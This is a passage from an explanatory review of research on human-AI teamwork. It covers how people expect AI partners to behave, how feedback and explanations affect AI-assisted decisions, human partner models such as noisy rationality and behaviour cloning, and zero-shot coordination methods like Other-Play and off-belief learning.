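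People can stick with a worse choice when the agent always gives way. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017), people and a robot jointly steered towards one of two goals, and the people initially preferred the worse one. When the robot simply followed, 15 of 17 people steered it to the worse goal in all three trials. When it adapted to the person but also tried to guide them, 9 of 16 had moved to the better goal by the last trial. The researchers predicted that a robot that never adapted would score highest, and the scores supported this.

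But a later study found that people disliked working with an agent that ignored them. In *Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Song and colleagues, 2025), people worked with an agent to catch moving targets for a shared score. One of the five agents, called Ignorant, played as if the person were not there. When there were at most five targets at a time, teams with Ignorant had the highest average score, although their human members scored less than people with any other agent. When people compared Ignorant with another agent, they chose Ignorant only 20 percent of the time. An agent called Omit, designed to take the person into account more, did almost as well for the team, and people chose it 65 percent of the time.

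People preferred agents whose scores were close to their own, and when targets were scarce they avoided agents that took the target the person was already chasing. Neither the person's own score nor the agent's score predicted which agent people chose. A designer who looked only at the team's average would have picked Ignorant, the least popular agent.

### What people expect from an AI

People have to predict what an unfamiliar AI will do. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) studied these predictions with the guessing game, in which the player whose number is closest to two thirds of the group's average wins. Seventy-two students each played for a £3 prize in groups of three, once against two other students and once against ChatGPT and Claude.

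The students chose 29 on average against people and 23 against the AI models (p = .004). Half chose a lower number against the models, and the share who chose 0 rose from 4.2 to 15.3 percent. Of the 11 who chose 0 against the models, six explained that the models could reason their way to 0. Four expected the models to cooperate so that everyone shared the prize, and one expected them to cooperate at least with each other.

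The order of the games weakens this result. Every student played against people first, and some may have chosen a lower number later because they understood the game better by then. In one of the four sessions, students had no practice before the human version. Without that session, the difference between the averages falls to 4.1 and is no longer significant (p = .153).

Barak and Costa-Gomes attribute the shift mainly to students with strong strategic reasoning. They identified 12 such students using other tasks, including the two-player version, in which 0 never loses. About a third of these students chose 0 against the models, compared with about a tenth of the others, but this difference was only marginally significant (p = .066). By the paper's main count, the strong reasoners made four of the 11 choices of 0, though another passage implies six, so much of the shift came from the other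 students.

The students who expected perfect reasoning were wrong. The models were ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, and both had answered 50. If a student chooses *g*, the target is

2/3 × (50 + 50 + *g*)/3 = (200 + 2*g*)/9

The table shows what this means for three choices.

| Student's choice | Target | Student's distance from target | Models' distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 27.8 |
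| 23 | 27.3 | 4.3 | 22.7 |
| 29 | 28.7 | 0.3 | 21.3 |

A choice of 0 is far from the target but closer than 50, so it wins the whole prize, as would any other number below 50. Students would therefore have earned the same whether they expected two perfect reasoners or two poor ones.

The expectation can help even against better players. In this three-player game, whenever both opponents choose the same number, any lower number wins. If two newer models both chose 20, which is about what they choose when told their opponents are people, the students' average choice of 23 would lose and 0 would win.

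In a common-payoff game, either partner can lower the reward for both by misjudging the other. With the payoffs in the first table, this happens when a person relies on an AI that seldom makes the efficient move, or when an AI relies on such a person. It also happens when a person expects too little of the AI. If the AI always makes the efficient move but the person doesn't trust it to and works alone, they both get 5 instead of 8.

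*Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) suggests that beliefs about a teammate can affect team performance. In its experiment, a human expert secretly controlled a supposed AI teammate. Teams with this teammate did worse than all-human teams, and the gap was larger on harder tasks. Belief may not be the only cause, because the paper also attributes the gap to the supposed AI's limited ability to adapt to the team's communication. The expert may therefore not have behaved as an ordinary human teammate would.

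### How people learn a partner's habits

Whatever people expect of an AI at first, they can learn from what it does. Someone who sees the agent take the same route several times can predict it next time and stay out of the way, as Carroll and colleagues' players did in the cramped kitchen. They don't need to know why the agent takes that route.

An average score doesn't show this learning. Suppose one pair delivers 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 soups in five rounds, while another delivers 4 in every round. Both average 4, but the first pair has tripled its deliveries and may still be improving. Its agent would look worse than the second pair's if a study tested only the first round, but better if it tested only the fifth. An average also doesn't show who adapted, so an agent may seem cooperative because the person has learned to step around it.

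In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) tried to measure cooperation separately from the score. They counted how often one *Overcooked* player's actions relied on the other's, for example when one cook puts down an onion and the other uses it. Agents with high scores often had few such interactions with either human models or real people, and the teams' scores did not reliably show how much the partners cooperated.

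### Feedback and explanations

People can learn when to trust an AI only if they can find out whether it was right, and most experiments on AI advice have not let them do so. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 74 studies in which people worked with an AI on tasks such as classifying images or predicting house prices. On average, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same studies to see what chance people had to learn.

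A typical study had one session of about 30 decisions, with no practice and no feedback on the correct answers. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback in any condition, and only three of those looked at how people's use of the AI changed over time. The table shows the average difference in performance between the human-AI team and whichever of the two did better alone. Differences are given as Hedges' *g*, in units of standard deviations, and a negative value means that the team did worse.

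| What people received | Number of results | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations but no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The last two rows are subsets of the first two. Explanations without feedback were associated with clearly worse results. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can check whether the AI was right. An explanation can make a wrong answer convincing, and without feedback a person may never find out that it was wrong.

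The estimate for explanations with feedback is uncertain because it rests on only 24 results and its interval includes zero. Max Planck Neuroscience's press release, *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), reports that teams with both "tended to outperform the better partner", which is fair if "tended" is read as a real qualification. There is stronger evidence that results with explanations were better when people also had feedback, with a difference of 0.60 and an interval from 0 to 0.94.

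None of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Adding each of the original meta-analysis's 12 other study characteristics to the comparison, one at a time, did not reverse the pattern. Berger and colleagues also found some direct evidence of learning. In the three studies for which they had decision-by-decision data, people learned to follow a better-performing AI when they had useful information about it, but not otherwise. The benefit of feedback may be larger than the table shows, because the averages include early decisions, made before people could learn much.

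In most of these tasks, the AI advised and the person decided. The person had to learn when to accept advice, whereas an *Overcooked* player also has to learn where the agent will go and when. Feedback may be easier to get in the game, because the player sees at once whether the soup was served, though not always whose mistake delayed it. A chatbot user may get no feedback. Stefan Herzog, one of the study's leaders, points out in the press release that a chatbot's own answers can be wrong, so they are not independent feedback.

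People can also get better results with an AI while becoming worse at doing the task alone. Liu, Christian and colleagues (*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, 2026) ran randomised experiments with 1,222 people, giving some of them about ten minutes of AI help with problems such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. These participants did better while they had the help, but afterwards they did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. A rising team score can therefore mean that the person has learned to rely on the AI, which is a problem if the AI is sometimes wrong or unavailable.

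### When the AI repeats what the person already knows

A person who knows how accurate an AI is can still misuse its advice by mistaking old information for new, an error called correlation neglect. For example, if a doctor and an AI have both noticed the same shadow on an X-ray, the AI's agreement is not a second piece of evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models mathematically how this error can cancel the benefit of AI advice. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) also modeled the problem and applied their model to real answers.

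Their model treats evidence as a collection of clues. Suppose a person has 20 equally useful clues about a yes-or-no question and the AI has 10, nine of which the person already has. Each clue is right on average but contains some random error. The reliability of the decision then depends on

(sum of the weights) / √(sum of the squared weights)

where the weight is how much each clue counts. The person alone gives 20 clues a weight of 1, so the result is 20/√20, or 4.47. With the AI there are 21 different clues, and counting each once gives 21/√21, or 4.58.

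Someone who ignores the overlap adds the AI's evidence to their own as if it were all new. Nine clues then count twice and 12 count once. The weights add up to 30 and their squares to 48, so the result is 30/√48, or 4.33. This is lower than the person's result alone because the random errors in the nine shared clues also count twice, and the one new clue does not make up for this. If the person alone is right 76.0 percent of the time, ideal use of the AI raises this to 76.6 percent and double-counting lowers it to 75.3 percent.

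Kong and colleagues work out when the harm occurs. Let *λ* be the share of the AI's clues that the person already has, and *β* the person's trust, meaning how strongly the AI's evidence counts compared with full weight. For a person who completely ignores the overlap, the AI's help lowers accuracy if

(AI's evidence) / (person's evidence) < (*β* + 2*λ* − 2) / *β*

In the example, *λ* is 0.9 and *β* is 1, so the threshold is 0.8. The AI has only half as much evidence as the person, which is below the threshold, so it does harm. Lower trust reduces the threshold, so distrust can protect someone from double-counting, but it also wastes a strong AI's new information.

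WebWire's press release *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* reports that a team with high overlap and neglect will do worse than either partner alone, and that a more capable AI makes this worse. The model gives a narrower result. The threshold is never above 1, so help can make a person less accurate only when the AI has less evidence than the person, and even then the team does better than the AI alone. Strengthening a weak AI can increase the harm at first, but a strong enough AI improves the person's accuracy.

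The model also only predicts this harm; Kong and colleagues did not observe it. They tested the model on 2,199 answers from ChatBench, the dataset Riedl and Weidmann used. People's accuracy rose from 61.2 percent alone to 82.4 percent with an AI. The estimated overlap was only 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. People gave the AI's evidence about 0.285 of its ideal weight, and at that weight the formula predicts harm only when the overlap is above 0.86. Kong and colleagues could also rule out that people ignored the overlap completely, but they could not tell from the data how aware of it people were.

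In this experiment, people lost more by giving the AI too little weight than by giving it too much. GPT-4o alone would have been right 88.4 percent of the time, compared with 85.1 percent for people working with it. Riedl and Weidmann started from the same experiment and found the opposite, that people with GPT-4o beat GPT-4o alone, but they put its accuracy alone at 71 percent. Kong and colleagues kept only the cases in which the AI recommended a definite answer.

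"Too little weight" may also be a harsh description of what people did. Kong and colleagues measured the strength of the AI's evidence on a question by how often the AI answered it correctly in up to 50 attempts. People saw only one conversation, so they could not know this figure and had reason to be cautious.

When people's first answers differed from GPT-4o's, they followed GPT-4o about 70 percent of the time. A simulated rule that used the person's confidence and the AI's record on the question followed GPT-4o 92 percent of the time, which raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. With Llama, the same rule did 1.4 points worse than the people had. Kong and colleagues attribute this to people being able to read Llama's reasoning and judge whether it made sense, while the rule had only the two numbers.

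## How can the way people decide be built into a partner model?

People have habits, attitudes to risk and limits on their speed, and an agent can plan around these only if its partner model represents them. A designer can build that model from a theory of how people choose, from recordings of what people did, or from both. A theory needs little data but may miss something important about how people choose, while recordings include everything people did but only in the situations that came up.

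### Noisy rationality

The usual theory is noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality. The earlier example of candy choices used a simple version of it. In the general form, the probability that a person takes action *a* is

*P*(*a*) = exp(*β* × *V*(*a*)) / Σ_*b* exp(*β* × *V*(*b*))

where *V*(*a*) is the action's value to the person and *β*, which was 1 in the candy example, sets how strongly value affects the choice. Suppose a cook can fetch an onion, worth 10, or a plate, worth 8.

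| *β* | Onion (10) | Plate (8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 98% | 2% |

When *β* is 0, the cook chooses at random, and as *β* rises, the cook behaves more like an optimiser. No *β* of 0 or more makes the plate more likely than the onion. If most people prefer the option with the lower value in the model, the model fits them best by treating their choices as random.

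The model also treats a steady habit as a series of unrelated errors. Suppose the cook fetches the plate four times in a row. With *β* at 0.5, the chance of this is about 1 in 190, yet the model's predicted probability that the cook will fetch the plate the fifth time is still only 27 percent. Re-estimating *β* from the four choices helps little, because it only lowers *β* to 0 and raises the prediction to 50 percent.

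*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces the single *β* with one that varies with the situation. The model can then treat a cook as careful at the pot and careless at the serving counter. This helps show where people make mistakes, but the model still can't make a worse option more likely than a better one unless *β* is negative.

### Learning a person's habits

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, apply the same idea to whole policies. Before seeing the person act, their model gives each policy *π* a probability proportional to

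exp(*β* × *J*(*π*))

where *J*(*π*) is the total reward the policy can expect to earn. The person has one policy and keeps it, so every action is evidence about which policy that is. Laidlaw and Dragan illustrate this with a commuter who has three routes to work and takes the same one four days in a row, although another is shorter. Noisy rationality predicts the best route on the fifth day, while their model predicts the one the commuter has been taking.

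An invented example shows the updating. Suppose the cook has one of two policies, fetching the plate nine times in ten or fetching the onion nine times in ten. These earn 8.2 and 9.8 on average, so with *β* at 0.5 their prior probabilities are 0.31 and 0.69. Bayes' rule then gives the following predictions.

| Plates fetched in a row so far | Next is a plate: noisy rationality | Next is a plate: distribution over policies |
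|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 35% |
| 1 | 27% | 74% |
| 2 | 27% | 88% |
| 4 | 27% | 90% |

A real game has far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that takes the state of the game and a list of 1,000 random numbers, with each list producing a different policy. The training favoured policies that earned high reward and differed from one another. It needed no human data, but the designer had to know what reward people were pursuing. To predict a person, they had 50,000 of these policies play the game and trained a second network to predict a player's next action from everything the player had done so far.

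They tested the predictions on the games between people that Carroll and colleagues had recorded in three of the *Overcooked* kitchens. Noisy rationality and a self-play agent predicted no better than random guessing. The distribution over policies did nearly as well as a model trained to imitate people in other games in the same kitchen, although it could learn only from the current game, which lasted about three minutes.

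These scores can be misleading because most of the recorded actions were pauses, so a model can do well by always predicting a pause. This is why one version with no information about the reward seemed to do about as well as the full model. When Laidlaw and Dragan left out the pauses, that version did badly. Noisy rationality did better than before, but still worse than the full model and the clone.

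Laidlaw and Dragan also trained cooking agents with partners drawn from the distribution, then paired them with a human proxy. These agents did better than agents trained with a noisily rational partner, and almost as well as agents trained with a clone. But agents that could remember their partner's earlier actions did about as well as those that could not. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect this is because the agents with memory were harder to train. The gain therefore didn't come from learning the partner's habits during play, and may have come from training with many different policies.

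### Adding attitudes to risk

A distribution over policies has to see a cautious person play safe before it expects caution. A theory of risk can predict the safe choice in advance. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, used cumulative prospect theory, which adjusts payoffs and probabilities before they enter the noisy-rationality formula. A gain of *R* counts as *R*^*α*, so with *α* below 1 each extra point adds less than the one before. Losses can count more than gains of the same size. A probability *p* of a gain counts as

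*w*(*p*) = *p*^*γ* / (*p*^*γ* + (1 − *p*)^*γ*)^(1/*γ*)

With *γ* at 0.6, for example, a 5 percent chance counts as about 13 percent and an 80 percent chance as about 60.

In one task, a person and a robot arm built a tower out of cups. A stable tower earned 20 points. A riskier one earned 105 but collapsed 80 percent of the time, so it averaged 21. Noisy rationality with *β* at 0.5 predicts a 38 percent chance that the person chooses the stable tower. If the person values points by their square root, as in the earlier example of risk aversion, the stable tower is worth 4.47 and the risky one is worth 0.2 × 10.25 = 2.05. The same formula then predicts a 77 percent chance that the person chooses the stable tower.

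Ten people built towers with the robot in a laboratory, and they chose the stable tower in 75 percent of trials. When the robot used the noisy rationality model, it often reached for a cup the person wanted. "The robot picked the same action as me, which increased time," one of them said. The pairs finished faster when the robot used the risk-aware model (t(9) = 2.89, p < .05). The robot's arm also travelled a shorter distance. Kwon and colleagues report this difference as significant, but t(9) = 2.24 gives a two-sided p-value of about .052, just above the usual .05 threshold.

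Kwon and colleagues also asked 30 people whether they would stop or accelerate at a yellow light. Running a red light would cost them $500, while stopping meant a fine for returning a rental car late. When the light had a 5 percent chance of turning red, accelerating was better on average, but most people stopped. When one option was much better, people chose it 93 percent of the time. Risk attitudes seem to matter most when the options have similar average outcomes.

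The risk-aware model fitted people's choices much better than noisy rationality in these surveys. However, this evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers fitted and scored the models on the same choices, which favours the model with more adjustable numbers. The laboratory trials are a better test, though a robot programmed only to expect the stable tower would probably have done as well.

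Designers can build in other biases in a similar way. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) started from the equation that an optimal planner solves and changed one part at a time. Giving less weight to future rewards produces a short-sighted person, and inflating the probability of good outcomes produces an optimist. In their simulations, an observer who knew the bias could sometimes learn more from a biased person than from a rational one. For example, a far-sighted driver may merge the same way whether or not he likes speed, while a short-sighted driver starts to overtake only if he likes speed, so the observer can infer his preference from how he drives.

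### Copying recorded play

In behaviour cloning, the designer records what people did in each state of a game and trains a network to give those actions a high probability. This needs no theory of how people choose, because the model picks up their habits, caution and slowness from the recordings. Carroll and colleagues had few recordings, so they fed their network 64 hand-picked facts about the game's kitchen, such as the player's position relative to the nearest onion, instead of the full state of the game.

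A clone whose only input is the current state blends the behaviour of the people it learned from. If half of them always go clockwise and half always go anticlockwise, the clone will choose between the two directions at random each time, which none of them does.

Cloning also fails outside the recorded situations. One wrong action can put the clone in a situation where it has no human action to copy, so it is likely to go wrong again. Suppose a clone errs 1 percent of the time in familiar situations. Over 20 steps, it makes 0.2 errors on average. In the worst case, where the first error makes every later step wrong too, the average is about 2.0 errors over 20 steps and 7.2 over 40, so doubling the length of the game nearly quadruples the errors.

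Carroll and colleagues' clones sometimes got stuck walking into each other, so the researchers made a clone act at random once it had stood in one place for three steps. Training an agent with a clone can make the weakness worse, because reinforcement learning will exploit any mistake by the clone that earns reward, even one no person would make. Carroll and colleagues suggest recording people as they play with the current agent, retraining the clone on those games and repeating the process.

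This remedy can fail when an agent never tries the behaviour it needs to learn about. Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, simulated a robot car that did best by merging in front of another driver, who would then make room. The robot predicted the driver's actions with a network first trained on recordings of the driver alone on the road. Those recordings included no reactions to other cars, so the robot let the driver pass. Collecting more data while the robot drove didn't help, because the robot never tried to merge and the driver therefore never made room. A model that assumed the driver wanted to make progress and avoid collisions predicted the reaction from the start.

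### Starting from optimal play

*Optimal Behavior Prior* (Yang, Carroll and Dragan, 2022) combines theory and recordings by assuming only that people are closer to optimal than to random. A clone's network usually starts with random settings, so it has to learn the basics of the game from scarce human data. Yang and colleagues first trained an agent by self-play on kitchens drawn from about 10 trillion layouts, then used its settings as the clone's starting point. The clone then only has to learn from the human data how people differ from good players.

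The clones were tested with a simulated human partly fitted to real play. One game was recorded in each of 40 kitchens, and half of the data was used for training. In five new kitchens, ordinary clones never delivered a soup, while clones that started from optimal play scored much closer to the simulated human. Yet both kinds of clone predicted the human's actions about equally well by cross-entropy. The ordinary clone achieved its cross-entropy score mainly by predicting that the human would wait, which the human did about 55 percent of the time. A designer who looked only at prediction scores would therefore have missed the ordinary clone's failure to deliver soups.

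Yang and colleagues then trained cooking agents with each clone. The agents trained with the improved clones earned the most with the simulated human in almost every test kitchen, though sometimes by a slim margin. These agents tended to stay out of the simulated human's way, while self-play agents often forced it to change course. The researchers did not test any of the agents with real people.

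### How the models handle three kinds of people

The table compares how these models would respond to a satisficer, a risk-averse person and someone who decides slowly. The entries are inferred from how the models work, because none of these experiments grouped people by decision style.

| Partner model | Satisficer | Risk-averse person | Slow person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy rationality | Favours the best option, even if the person finds another acceptable one first | Favours the higher average payoff | Treats each pause as a separate error |
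| Distribution over policies | Learns a choice that the person repeats | Expects the safe option after seeing the person choose it | Can learn that the person pauses often, but gives very slow policies little weight at first |
| Prospect theory | Same as noisy rationality | Can predict the safe option in advance | Same as noisy rationality |
| Behaviour cloning | Copies choices from recorded situations | Copies the mix of attitudes in the recordings | Copies how often people paused |
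| Cloning from optimal play | Same as cloning, with less data | Same as cloning, with less data | Same as cloning, with less data |

None of these models includes an aspiration level or an order of search. Suppose a cook accepts anything worth 7 or more and takes the first such thing in reach. If a plate and an onion both qualify and each is nearer half the time, the cook takes each half the time. A noisily rational model fits these choices best with *β* at 0, which amounts to assuming that the cook chooses at random, although anyone who could see the kitchen could predict every choice. A model trained to imitate the cook can learn the pattern if its inputs include the distances, as Carroll and colleagues' did.

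Slowness is also difficult to model because people react with a delay. A person with a reaction time of a fifth of a second responds to the kitchen as it was a fifth of a second earlier, while a clone that pauses as often as a person does still responds to the kitchen as it is now.

### Partners with human reaction times

In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) built this delay into simulated partners. They used *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags. In their version, one partner controls the main engine and the other controls the side thrusters, so neither can land alone. Both receive the same reward, which falls if they waste fuel, crash or land outside the flags.

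The game runs at 50 frames a second. Each simulated partner has its own typical delays, which vary from moment to moment and are skewed like human reaction times.

- It sees the game 80 to 110 milliseconds late.
- Its actions take another 60 to 80 milliseconds to reach the controls.
- After starting an action, it has to wait 120 to 150 milliseconds before starting another.
- It has to hold each press for at least 80 milliseconds.

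The partners also miss small changes in speed and tilt. The smallest change they notice depends on the size of what they are judging, as it does in people. Small changes add up, so a partner notices a gradual drift once it is large enough.

Simmons and colleagues trained the partners to earn as much reward as they could within these limits. The partners are therefore still optimisers, and they differ only in their delays and perception. The design does not make them settle for a good-enough landing or avoid risk.

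To see whether the partners played like people, the researchers asked 20 colleagues who were new to the game to play ten solo games each. The same ten starting positions then went to 45 constrained agents and 45 agents without limits. The researchers compared 22 features of play using the energy distance

*E* = 2 × avg|*X* − *Y*| − avg|*X* − *X*′| − avg|*Y* − *Y*′|

where *X* and *X*′ are random players from one group and *Y* and *Y*′ are random players from the other. It measures how far apart the groups are, allowing for the variation within each, and it is 0 if they are identical. The constrained agents were 4.12 from the people, and the unconstrained ones 7.41. The 95 percent interval for the difference ran from 1.64 to 4.86, so the constrained agents were clearly closer.

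The agents were still easy to tell from people. When the researchers split the human players into random halves, the halves were only 1.19 apart on average, with a 95 percent range of 0.57 to 3.03. These figures are rough because each half had just ten people. The table shows where the agents resembled people and where they did not.

| Feature | People | Constrained agents | Unconstrained agents |
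|---|---|---|---|
| Average side-thruster press | 299 ms | 280 ms | 47 ms |
| Average main-engine press | 562 ms | 353 ms | 98 ms |
| Side-thruster presses per second | 0.94 | 1.62 | 6.12 |
| Score | 77 | 109 | 286 |
| Time with side thrusters off | 70% | 57% | 71% |
| Time with no control in use | 45% | 31% | 45% |
| Left–right imbalance | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Variety of side-thruster input (bits) | 1.00 | 1.28 | 1.07 |
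| Delay before correcting a tilt | 286 ms | 131 ms | 146 ms |

On the last five features, the constrained agents were less like people than the unconstrained agents. They left the controls alone less often, used left and right more evenly and corrected tilts sooner. The faster correction is surprising because information took at least 140 milliseconds to pass through a constrained agent. These agents may have learned to act before they could see the tilt. Simmons and colleagues acknowledge that the perceptual limits don't apply to the craft's rotation speed, so an agent can work out the angle from that speed. Optimisation tends to favour such ways around the limits, but people seem not to have used this one.

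Scores also varied much more among people than among the constrained agents, with standard deviations of 211 and 50 points respectively. The agents' delays and blurred perception reproduced some of the average person's play, but not the variation among the people an agent would meet.

Simmons and colleagues next trained agents to run the main engine while a constrained partner ran the side thrusters. They compared these agents with agents trained by three other methods: population-based training, having two agents learn together, and fictitious co-play, which uses saved partners from different stages of learning. They trained ten agents with each method and tested them in 96,000 games with partners of all four kinds, nearly all of them new to the agents.

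| Training method | Score with partners of the kind used in training | Score with the other three kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained partners | 203.4 | 266.6 |
| Population-based training | 277.9 | 242.9 |
| Fictitious co-play | 280.1 | 232.6 |
| Two agents learning together | 242.7 | 222.7 |

Only the agents trained with constrained partners did better with other kinds of partner. Simmons and colleagues conclude that these agents, unlike the population-trained and co-play agents, do not depend on how their partners were made. But constrained partners were the hardest for every agent, so agents trained with them went on to easier partners, while the other agents met the hardest ones for the first time. Without the constrained partners, the drop shrinks from 34.9 points to 10.0 for population-based training and from 47.6 to 22.5 for fictitious co-play.

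A fairer comparison uses only artificial partners of kinds that neither method trained with. In that comparison, the agents trained with constrained partners matched the strongest alternatives. They scored 4.5 points less than population-trained agents and 4.0 points more than co-play agents, and neither difference is distinguishable from zero. They beat the agents that had learned together by 27.5 points.

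None of the trained agents had yet played with people. Simmons and colleagues have planned a study in which 100 people will play alone and with agents from all four methods. It will also test whether scores with artificial partners predict scores with people.

### When a wrong human model is worse than none

An agent that uses a bad model of people can do worse than one that ignores how people differ from itself. In Yang and colleagues' simulations, agents trained with an ordinary clone scored lower than self-play agents. Yang and colleagues conclude that in *Overcooked*, assuming an optimal partner works well unless the designer has a good enough human model. They think this is partly because people in such simple kitchens use strategies much like those of self-play agents, and their main shortcoming is that they are slower.

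This can happen with the payoffs of 8, 1 and 5 from the earlier example. Suppose the person makes the efficient move 65 percent of the time. Relying on the person then earns 5.55 on average, and working alone earns 5. A human model that estimates 50 percent is closer to the truth than the self-play agent's 100 percent. But its estimate is below the 57 percent threshold for relying on the person, so the agent using it works alone and earns less.

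The self-play agent also has a partner model, so the objection compares two wrong models. The model with the smaller error doesn't always lead to the better action.

The problem is more serious when an agent has to work out what a person wants. Chan and colleagues simulated people with various biases and had an observer infer their goals. When the observer used the standard "noisily rational" model, which treats people as rational apart from random error, its results could be worse than if it had kept its initial guess. It did better than with this model when it knew the type of bias, even without knowing its exact strength.

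Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how much harm a small error can do. They proved that when actions are continuous, such as steering angles, a human model can be extremely close to a person's real behaviour and still produce a badly wrong estimate of the person's goals. The proof relies on a contrived person who departs from the model at exactly the recorded actions. For better-behaved cases they proved that

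average squared error in the inferred goals ≤ (2/*c*) × average error of the human model

where *c* is larger when changes in a person's goals have a clearer effect on behaviour. Halving the model's error then halves the maximum error in the goals. This requires, roughly, that making chocolate more rewarding never leads someone who already prefers chocolate to switch to vanilla. Some simple navigation problems break the condition, but many common biases satisfied it in their experiments. The guarantee covers inferred goals and not the score a pair will earn. In *Overcooked* the goal is known, and an agent can still fail by mispredicting one move.

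A wrong model can also work well. Swamy and colleagues tested their goal-based model on simulated drivers who broke its assumptions, including short-sighted drivers, drivers with weaker control of the car and drivers who panicked. The robot usually still did at least as well as one that had learned to predict the driver from data. This was partly luck. With an aggressive driver, the model wrongly predicted that the driver would slow down a lot. The robot could plan only a few steps ahead, and this error led it to merge, which helped it later. Swamy and colleagues expect models learned from data to do better in most other tasks, given enough of the right data. Their result also means a designer can't choose a partner model by its prediction score alone, and has to test how well the agent performs with it.

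## Can an agent learn to work with people without human data?

Recording people is slow and expensive, and an agent trained with a poor model of them can do worse than one trained without any human data. Researchers have therefore tried to prepare agents to work with people using simulation alone. Some methods stop the agent from relying on arbitrary conventions, some train it with a wider range of partners, and others vary its training task.

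### Relabelling the game

Other-Play prevents an agent and its copy from agreeing on a private code. The designer first lists the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling it that leave the rules and rewards unchanged, such as swapping red and yellow throughout *Hanabi*. In each practice game, the algorithm gives each player a random relabelling from the list, so a hint that one player sends as "red" may reach the other as "yellow". Self-play maximises *J*(π¹, π²), the reward of the agent and its copy. Hu and colleagues instead maximise

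average over *φ* of *J*(π¹, *φ*(π²))

where *φ* is a relabelling and *φ*(π²) is the copy's policy with its labels changed in that way. If the agent uses "red" to mean "play your newest card", the copy will often misunderstand, so the code earns little reward and the agent drops it. In the lever game, the 0.9 lever becomes the best choice because it is the only one that no relabelling changes.

Hu and colleagues proved that if two designers both use Other-Play, neither can do better by switching to another learning method. The proof assumes that the partner has also been prepared in this way to work with strangers, which is not true of people. Other-Play also requires the designer to know the game's symmetries. Li and colleagues point out that it can turn into ordinary self-play when a game has no symmetries or nobody has identified them.

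Hu and colleagues report that their agents scored higher with human players than self-play agents did, but call these results preliminary. In the 29-person *Hanabi* study described earlier, an Other-Play agent did not score higher with people than an agent with hand-written rules did.

### Taking hints literally

Relabelling does not remove every private code. If two *Hanabi* agents agree that any colour hint means "discard your oldest card", the code works however the colours are relabelled. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) addresses such codes by having an agent interpret its partner's past actions as if they were random, but plan as if the partner will play well from now on.

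Suppose a hint tells a player that a card is green, and 30 percent of the green cards it could be are playable. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this card is playable is

0.3*a* / (0.3*a* + 0.7*b*)

where *a* is the probability that the partner gives this hint when the card is playable, and *b* is the probability when it is not. If the partner only ever hints at playable cards, *b* is 0 and the card is certainly playable. A partner who hints at random is equally likely to give the hint in both cases, so the probability stays at 0.3. The off-belief agent uses the second calculation, and learns only that the card is green.

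It then chooses by the noisy-rationality formula, where an action's value is the reward the agent can expect after taking it, under its two assumptions. *T* replaces 1/*β*, so a small *T* makes the agent choose the best action almost every time. Hu and colleagues proved that for any *T* above 0, only one policy satisfies this rule. In principle, separate training runs should therefore produce the same agent, rather than agents with conflicting conventions.

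This method differs from level-k reasoning by assuming good play in the future. A level-1 player expects a random partner to stay random, so it has no reason to spend a turn on a hint the partner won't use. An off-belief agent gives useful hints because it expects the partner to act on the facts. In *Hanabi*, such agents averaged 20.92 out of 25 when playing with copies of themselves, without relying on any convention.

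Repeating the procedure adds conventions gradually. A second-level agent interprets its partner's past moves as if a first-level agent had made them. If the partner passes up a move that looks good, the agent infers that the partner sees a reason to avoid it. Fukushima and Puphal compared agents at levels 1 to 5 with people from an online *Hanabi* community. On the conventions that both groups use, people did no better than level-2 agents, though they used them both earlier and later in the game than the agents did. This suggests that an agent needs only a few levels to match people on shared conventions, but it may still miss conventions that only people use.

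Off-belief agents also did well in the *Hanabi* tests described earlier, with both people and human proxies. Like Other-Play, off-belief learning suits a partner who is competent but has no prior agreement with the agent. Such a partner takes the hint "green" as a fact about the card, works out what to do with it and does it. Neither method prepares an agent for someone who sees that a move is good but holds back because it is risky, or who takes the first move that seems good enough.

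With the payoffs of 8, 1 and 5 from the first table, relying on the partner and working alone are not interchangeable, so Other-Play has nothing to relabel. If the partner replies after seeing the agent's action, an agent trained with off-belief learning has no past moves to interpret and expects the best reply. Both agents therefore always rely on the partner, as a self-play agent does.

### Practising with half-trained partners

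To learn when not to rely on a partner, an agent has to train with some partners that perform badly. Fictitious Co-Play, a method developed by Strouse and colleagues, produces such partners with little extra work. They trained 32 self-play agents from different random starting points and saved each one at three stages: before any training, when it reached half of its final reward, and at the end. The resulting partners vary in their conventions because of the different starting points, and in skill because they were saved at different stages. The researchers then froze all 96 partners and trained a new agent to earn the highest average reward with them.

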